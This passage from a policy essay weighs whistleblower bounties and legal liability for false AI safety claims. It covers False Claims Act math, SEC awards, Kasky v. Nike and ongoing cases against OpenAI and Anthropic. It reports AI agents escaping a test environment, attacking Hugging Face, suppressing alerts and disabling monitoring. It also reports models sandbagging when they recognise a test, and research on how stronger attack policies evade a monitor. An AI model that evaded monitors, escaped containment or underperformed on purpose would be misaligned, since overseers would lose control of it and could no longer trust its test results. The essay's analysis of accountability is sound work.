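None of the four companies paid a fine. The FTC generally can't impose one for a first deceptive claim, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual way of recovering money for consumers in court. A company that later violates an FTC order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC has no award programme. If Congress had given it one that paid whistleblowers 30% of the penalty, they would have received nothing in any of its three cases. A bounty for consumer cases would need either a fixed payment or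 a new penalty for first offences.

States can often seek fines immediately. In October 2026, eight states separately sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arkansas accuses the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe while knowing of serious risks, and wants $10,000 per violation (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). It also wants a court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for younger users. The allegations are unproven, and a court would still have to decide which of OpenAI's statements were specific enough to mislead anyone.

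### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC has also been investigating the frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the probe includes METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

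On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. According to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, the agency asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials matter most for honesty because investigators can compare what a company told customers with its own records.

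On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that a spokesperson said, without giving names, that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the probe could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

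The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence, and it can close an investigation without accusing anyone. It has not publicly accused either company of deception in this one. Anthropic has told investors that it expects disproportionate scrutiny from the government, so some people will see any eventual case as political. But the subpoenas show that the government can obtain internal test records without paying an insider. An insider could still save investigators time by telling them which of the thousands of documents contradict a public claim.

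### Rewards for tips to the SEC

The SEC's award programme can already pay for a tip about a false AI safety claim if the claim misled investors and the case meets the other conditions. Awards range from 10 to 30 percent, so a qualifying whistleblower in BP's $525 million settlement would have received between $52.5 million and $157.5 million.

Fraud in selling a private company's shares is also illegal, even when the buyers are venture capital funds. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a private shopping start-up, of raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers overseas completed the purchases by hand. An AI developer that showed investors a false safety result in a private funding round could face a similar case.

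A public listing widens this route considerably, and Anthropic, a leading developer, now has one. Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed for a public offering. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 after it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI remains private, although it had submitted a confidential draft filing by June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it still had work to do on safety and alignment.

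A listed company has to make many more statements to investors than a private one. It files quarterly and annual reports, which its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify. If the document that registered its shares contains a material falsehood, buyers can sue without proving that the company knew it was false. Because the public can trade the shares, a claim on the company's website is also more likely to reach investors, as in *SolarWinds*.

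Warnings about risk can mislead. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company's filing warns that autonomous AI could cause security failures and liabilities that insurance may not cover. Such warnings usually protect a company, but not if it describes a problem as only possible when it has already happened. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent, the Ninth Circuit let investors sue because the company had allegedly not disclosed a privacy flaw in the Google+ social network while referring them to general warnings about such risks. An engineer who knew that a safeguard had already failed could have useful evidence even if her employer had never published a false number.

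Employees also have better protection from retaliation when their company is publicly listed. The Dodd-Frank Act does not protect employees of a private company who report securities fraud only to their managers, because the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report such fraud internally.

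A small contract weakens the whistleblower's case, however. Franzen reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first six months of 2026. At that rate, a $24 million contract spread over two years would bring in less than 0.1% of revenue, so a lie that affected only that contract might not matter to a reasonable investor. A false claim about the safeguards on the company's main model would be far more likely to matter, particularly if customers might abandon the model or regulators might restrict it in response.

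On the earlier assumptions, the engineer would also need an award of about $2.8 million to break even. The SEC would have to collect $9.2 million if it paid her 30%, or $27.6 million if it paid 10%. She might also have to wait under SEC rules. People whose main job is compliance or internal audit generally can't earn an award until 120 days after they report the problem internally, and a developer might argue that this restriction covers staff who audit its safety tests.

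In July 2024, whistleblowers in the AI industry complained to the SEC that OpenAI had made employees sign agreements waiving their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. An enforceable waiver would let a company cancel a bounty before anyone had anything to report, but the SEC's rule against silencing whistleblowers also covers these agreements.

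### Private suits and free speech

An award programme still depends on an agency that is willing to act. California once let almost anyone sue over a company's false public statements. The leading case shows the appeal of that approach and the main objection to it.

In the 1990s critics accused Nike of relying on Asian factories that underpaid and mistreated workers. Nike denied it in press releases, letters to newspapers, and letters to university presidents and athletics directors. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued in 1998, alleging that the denials were false. His evidence included a leaked audit, done for Nike by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, that found serious violations at a factory in Vietnam. Kasky did not claim that Nike had harmed him personally.

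Nike argued that its statements were part of a public debate and so had strong First Amendment protection. The state can punish false commercial speech much more easily. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that the statements were commercial, because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included likely customers. On that reasoning, a developer that published a false test result while arguing against an AI safety bill could not escape liability just because the bill was a matter of public debate, though its opinion of the bill would still be fully protected.

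The dissenting judges objected that the rule was one-sided because Nike's critics could make careless errors with little legal risk, while Nike could be sued for similar errors in its replies. AI developers could make the same complaint, since they often argue with outside researchers about how dangerous their models are. Nike responded to the suit by withholding its next corporate responsibility report, which is some evidence that such suits can make companies disclose less.

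The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the free-speech question. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, which went to a labour-monitoring group, so no court decided whether its statements were false. In 2004 California voters limited private suits under these laws to people who had lost money or property because of the violation. Kasky could not bring his case today, nor could an engineer who had lost no money or property because of her employer's false figure.

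A law that paid insiders to sue over public safety claims would revive the objection. Legislators could answer much of it by limiting the law to factual statements about a developer's own tests and safeguards, and requiring proof that the developer knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Kasky did not have to prove knowledge or recklessness, because the California laws he used also covered innocent mistakes.

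## AI evaluation and safeguard claims tested against these rules

The 99% figure is only one kind of safety claim. Developers also describe how they ran their tests, tell customers which safeguards are switched on, promise to take certain steps before releasing a model, and give opinions about risk. These statements differ in how easily a court could determine that they were false and that the developer knew it.

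| Type of statement | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Test result | "Our safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests." |
| Test method | "Outside experts wrote the requests we used." |
| Active safeguard | "Our filter checks every request." |
| Promise | "We will not release a model whose safeguards block less than 95%." |
| Judgement | "The risk that this model will help someone build a weapon is low." |

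### Test results

A reported result is false if the test it refers to produced a different result. Suppose a bid says "our safeguards blocked 99% of 1,000 dangerous requests in the March test", but the March log shows 910 blocked. The claim can be shown to be false without arguing about what makes a good test. If the bid says only that the safeguards "block 99% of dangerous requests", the developer can defend the claim by pointing to any test in which they blocked that share.

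Fina and Suzor expect AI contractors to argue that they could not have known about a flaw, because a model's behaviour can drift and even its makers can't fully explain its outputs. That defence is much weaker for a test result than for a claim about future performance. The developer can know that 90 requests got through without understanding why, and an email to the manager who signed the bid could prove that it knew.

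Materiality is less certain. Fina and Suzor point out that agencies knowingly accept some inaccuracy when they buy AI, so a developer could argue that the agency never relied on the exact figure. But an agency that would have tolerated 97% has not necessarily agreed to 91%. The court in *Aerojet* reasoned similarly about how far a contractor fell short of its security rules.

The developer may also have retrained or replaced the model by the time a case reaches court, so the parties can't repeat the test. The engineer's case would then depend on stored records of the requests, the settings and the exact version tested. Knowing where the developer keeps those records would help the engineer far more than a screenshot of the 91% result.

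### Test methods

Suppose the safeguards did block 99% of the test requests, but the developer's own staff wrote those requests after studying what the filter could catch. If the bid says outside experts wrote them, its description of the test is false even though the 99% figure is accurate.

Falsity is usually simple to establish here, since outside experts either wrote the requests or didn't. The relator can prove it with contracts, payment records and the files' editing history, without rerunning the test. The people who ran the test would know whether the claim was true, but the manager who signed the bid might not.

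The developer's best defense is that the lie about who wrote the test requests made no difference, because the safeguards still blocked 99% of them. To show that the lie was material, the engineer would need evidence that independence mattered to the agency or affected the result. A second test might provide that evidence if the safeguards blocked only 91% of requests that outside experts did write. A contract that required outside testers would also provide it.

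### Active safeguards

A safeguard can perform well in a test and be off when customers use the model. Suppose the filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests when it is on, but the developer turns it off for one request in twelve to speed up the service. If nothing else blocks those requests, the overall rate is:

11/12 × 99% = about 91%

The test result in the bid is accurate, but the statement that the filter checks every request is false.

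Such a statement may also be true when the developer makes it and false a month later. The case then depends on when engineers switched the filter off, who knew, and which invoices the company sent afterwards. MORSECORP's uncorrected security score raised the same problem. System logs normally record such changes, but outsiders can't see the logs.

California is now suing OpenAI over such statements. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its monitoring as robust and its test environments as secure. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and, by OpenAI's own account, learned of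 the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

OpenAI has replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company also points to its published technical reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations, and much will depend on OpenAI's exact words. A company can truthfully say that it monitors its agents even if the monitoring misses something, but a claim of "constant oversight" would be easier to disprove.

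If an agent switches off a safeguard, the developer's managers may sincerely believe it is still on. Boone notes that the lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that had already caught its agents doing this would find it harder to plead ignorance.

The case also suggests that an insider could help investigators by telling them which logs to demand. The state served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and says in its complaint that OpenAI responded with public information and a few dozen redacted messages. An insider who helped would collect no bounty, however, because the state sued under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws.

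### Promises in safety frameworks

Broken promises, omissions and false statements are easy to confuse. A developer breaks a promise if it commits to not releasing a model whose safeguards block less than 95%, then measures 91% and releases it anyway. If its release notes leave out the 91% result, that is an omission. If they state that the model met the 95% threshold, the developer has made a false statement.

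False statements create liability more readily than omissions or broken promises. An omission is usually unlawful only if a law or contract required the missing information, or if leaving it out made what the developer did say misleading. A broken promise is fraud only if the developer never meant to keep it, though SB 53 separately requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

Outsiders often can't tell these failures apart. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024. They divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if the researchers found public documents, dated by the end of 2024, showing that it had done what it promised.

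The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly, and companies may have had good reason to keep their security measures secret. Some commitments also suited the companies poorly, since a few that promised to protect model weights largely did not develop models. An employee could say whether her company had taken measures that it did not publish.

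Frameworks under SB 53 are more specific, but they still leave room for dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cybersecurity risk OpenAI had rated "high". The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

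OpenAI disputed that reading. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgement, though it said it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

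Under the Supreme Court's approach in *SuperValu*, a fraud case would depend on what OpenAI believed when it released the model. The safety report published with the model helps the company because it set out OpenAI's interpretation before the public accusation. An internal message in which staff agreed that the framework required the safeguards would help the other side, and only an insider could point to it.

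The Midas Project's second allegation, in September, concerned missing risk tiers. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control, meaning that a model escapes human direction. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the three major releases that followed: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra.

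OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately or never assigned them. If each release were a violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, and a 30 percent bounty would pay $900,000 to an employee who knew.

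The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation after the first allegation, and neither allegation has led to a publicly known penalty. The Midas Project found both problems by comparing public documents, without the offer of a reward, so a bounty seems unnecessary for that kind of work. A bounty would be more useful for learning what happened inside the company.

### Judgements about risk

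"The risk is low" is the hardest statement to challenge because it gives no number and refers to an event that may never happen. Even a disaster would not prove it false, since unlikely events sometimes occur.

In a 2015 securities case against the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that a company can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. On that reasoning, a developer that called the risk low without running any relevant test, or that hid the 91% result, could be liable to investors.

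Actual judgements are heavily qualified. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the expected harm from known misalignment in its models as "low" and describes other possibilities as "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". It also lists the limits of its evidence, including that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An employee who thought "somewhat unlikely" should have been "somewhat likely" would not have a fraud case, because she would only be disagreeing with her employer's judgement.

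Outside review makes bad faith harder to prove but does not rule it out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclose that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But unlike an insider, reviewers who see only a developer's report can't discover a test that it leaves out.

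The best evidence against a risk judgement is probably an internal warning that contradicts it. Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing such warnings while marketing ChatGPT (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A single warning proves little, though, because a careful developer encourages staff to object and sometimes decides they are wrong. The warning is stronger evidence if the person who signed the public judgement privately agreed with the warning.

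### Accurate results that mislead

A developer can report every number correctly and still give a false impression. The simplest way is to make little effort to defeat its own safeguards. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied a monitor that OpenAI had used to flag dangerous behaviour by AI agents. They kept the tasks the same and varied how much they optimised the attempts to get past the monitor. With a single method of attack, the monitor missed between 0.5% and 20.8% of harmful attempts.

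A developer could therefore say that the same monitor catches 99.5% or 79.2% of attacks, and either figure would honestly report a test result. Griffin and colleagues add that nobody yet has a convincing way to show which attacks best represent real use. A developer that tried only simple attacks may have made a defensible choice. The case for fraud is much stronger if the developer knew that a better attack had succeeded and published only the result of the easier test.

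Choosing among runs can also inflate a result. Suppose the true blocking rate is 97%, and each run uses 100 fresh requests. One run has about a 19% chance of producing a score of 99% or better. The chance that at least one of ten runs does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.19)^10 = about 88%

A developer that publishes its best run could report 99% with a real log to support it. But if the true rate is 91%, ten runs have less than a 1% chance of producing a 99% score, so a gap that large suggests a different test or a false figure. The engineer should look for those before accusing anyone of picking a lucky run.

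The model may also distort the result. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that models that recognise a test sometimes underperform on purpose to look less capable, or behave more cooperatively than they otherwise would. For example, a model might refuse 99% of dangerous requests when it suspects a test and 91% when it doesn't.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in 2026. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, reports the institute's finding that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

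In its own audit of the model, Anthropic looked for cases where awareness of a test affected a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company for measuring this but objects that the result gives little indication of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse.

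Saying that a developer's safety test could have been better is fair scientific criticism but a poor basis for a fraud suit. A developer isn't hiding an estimate it never made. That would change if an engineer had measured 91% in tests disguised as ordinary use and the company then published 99% without mentioning those tests. The bounty should reward her for revealing the 91% result, not for criticizing the test behind the published figure.

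### A $1 licence and a defence contract

Under the FCA, the sanction depends heavily on how much the government paid. O'Melveny puts federal spending on AI at close to $10 billion, but some of the best-known deals involve almost no money. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer agencies their models for $1 for a year. A month earlier, the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

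The table applies those prices to a hypothetical fraud. A $200 million contract ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, so the example assumes it has paid half, or $100 million, in 24 invoices.

| | $1 licence, one invoice | Defence contract, $100 million paid |
|---|---|---|
| Triple damages if the model was worthless | $3 | $300 million |
| Triple damages if it was worth 10% less | $0.30 | $30 million |
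| Triple damages if the agency lost nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Penalties | $14,308 to $28,619 | about $343,000 to $687,000 |

The dispute over damages hardly matters for the $1 licence, because the penalty makes up nearly all of what the developer would owe. A relator would receive between about $2,100 and $8,600, which would not persuade an engineer to risk her job. If 100 agencies each paid a separate $1 invoice, the penalties could total $1.4 million to $2.9 million. If the developer gave the model away, the FCA would probably not apply, because the developer would have asked for no money.

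The lie could still be very profitable. A developer might accept $1 now to get thousands of officials used to its model, then charge full price under a larger contract. If it repeated the 99% figure in the later bid, the relator could sue over that contract. If it didn't, she would have to show that the earlier lie had led the agency to sign it.

With the defence contract, the parties would dispute how much the false figure cost the government. The developer could argue that safeguards blocking 91% of dangerous requests were about 92% as effective as safeguards blocking 99%, and that they were only one part of a product that otherwise worked. The government could answer that nine times as many dangerous requests got through and that it would never have bought such a model. If an official had acted on a bad output, the developer could also argue, as Fina and Suzor anticipate, that the official's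 own judgement caused the harm.

The cybersecurity settlements give a rough idea of what the developer might owe on a $100 million contract. It would owe about $3 million if it paid the same proportion of the contract's value as Georgia Tech did, and about $74 million if it paid the same proportion as LOGZONE.

The engineer could come out ahead even if the government didn't prove the model worthless. A 20% share would cover her expected loss if a court found that the model was worth about 4.5% less than the agency paid, on the earlier assumptions about her career and a 50% chance of success. Her reward depends more on the size of the contract than on the seriousness of the lie. A false claim about a weapons safeguard under a $1 licence would earn her almost nothing, while an exaggeration about a minor feature in a defence contract could earn her a large reward.

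### Whether liability rewards silence

The most serious objection to a bounty on false statements is that a developer can avoid it by saying less. A company that publishes vague principles instead of a detailed framework gives whistleblowers nothing to compare with its conduct. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to choose rules that are hard to break.

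Even an honest developer has an incentive to withhold test results. If publishing an extra result carries a 2% chance of a wrongful $12.5 million judgment, the expected cost is $250,000 before legal fees, which is more than most voluntary disclosures bring in as business.

There is some evidence that liability leads companies to disclose less, since Nike withheld a report after Kasky sued. But companies also disclose little without it. Wang and colleagues found little public evidence on many of the White House commitments, which carried no penalty for breaking them. Developers have other reasons for secrecy, such as security and competition, so abolishing liability would not make them open. It is unknown how much less they would disclose if there were a bounty.

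Supporters of disclosure laws reply that the state can require developers to disclose information. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended independent checks, protection for whistleblowers and clear standards for what companies publish.

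A disclosure requirement works only if the penalty for withholding a result is at least as large as the penalty for lying about it. Suppose a developer measures 91% and would lose $6 million of profit by admitting it. Falsely claiming 99% in a bid exposes it to about $12.5 million under the FCA. Omitting the figure from a public report might cost it at most $1 million under SB 53, so it would choose to omit it. A government buyer can solve this by refusing to pay until it receives the result. For statements to the public, legislators would have to raise the fine for missing information.

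The requirement must also cover the right events. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not think the attack on Hugging Face met SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. If a company kept a similar attack quiet, an employee who knew about it might therefore have no reporting violation to expose.

A fixed format would help with omissions like the one the Midas Project alleges. OpenAI published assessments, but under a different framework from the one containing the four risk categories. On a standard form with a box for loss of control, a blank would have been obvious, and the company could not have said that another document covered the subject.

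A reporting format with a single box for "percentage blocked" would do little good, because Griffin and colleagues got miss rates from 0.5% to 20.8% for the same monitor. Developers would also learn to train their safeguards on the official test. Bommasani and colleagues describe the science of AI evaluation as immature, so a format written today might soon measure the wrong thing.

The form should therefore ask mostly about the method: which version the developer tested, who attacked it, how long they tried, how many runs the developer discarded, and whether the model showed signs of recognising the test. These questions would remain useful after the tests changed. They would also turn many misleading omissions into false statements about what the developer did, which an insider can use records to disprove.

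### Which remedy suits which claim

The choice between a full qui tam right and an award programme depends on the type of claim.

| Type | Qui tam suit | Award programme |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Strong if the false figure reached a federal buyer and the log survives | Better for figures that only investors or the public saw |
| Test method | Strong on falsity, but damages may be small | Could pay a fixed sum when there is no measurable loss |
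| Active safeguard | Provable from logs, but the case may be slow and secret | Agency could demand a repair immediately |
| Promise | Weak unless the developer never meant to keep it | Agency could first ask what the promise meant |
| Judgement | Weak, and likely to attract sincere but mistaken suits | Agency could read the internal evidence before accusing anyone |

The case for qui tam suits is strongest for claims about test results and methods, because the relator needs little help from the government to prove that a log records 91%. An agency is also most likely to have a conflict of interest over these claims, as the customer that chose the model. The Justice Department could still have the suit dismissed, so a qui tam right protects the relator better when officials neglect her claim than when they are hostile to it.

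For an active safeguard, speed matters more than the size of the reward. The cybersecurity suits with known dates took more than two years on average to settle. If the engineer reports that the filter is off for one request in twelve, the public needs the developer to turn it back on within a week. The government can investigate a sealed complaint quickly, but an agency that can order a repair would be better placed to act on a tip.

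Promises and judgements need an award programme mainly because courts would make more mistakes about them. In the earlier example of an unreliable court, false reports more than halved the largest lie that the law could deter. An agency with technical staff could drop a mistaken tip before the developer had to hire a lawyer. It could also combine tips, since one employee may know what the framework required and another may know what the company did.

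Outside the SEC, no whistleblower bounty programme exists for most AI claims. An engineer with proof that a public safety claim is false can still report it to any of several officials, but most of them cannot pay her a reward.
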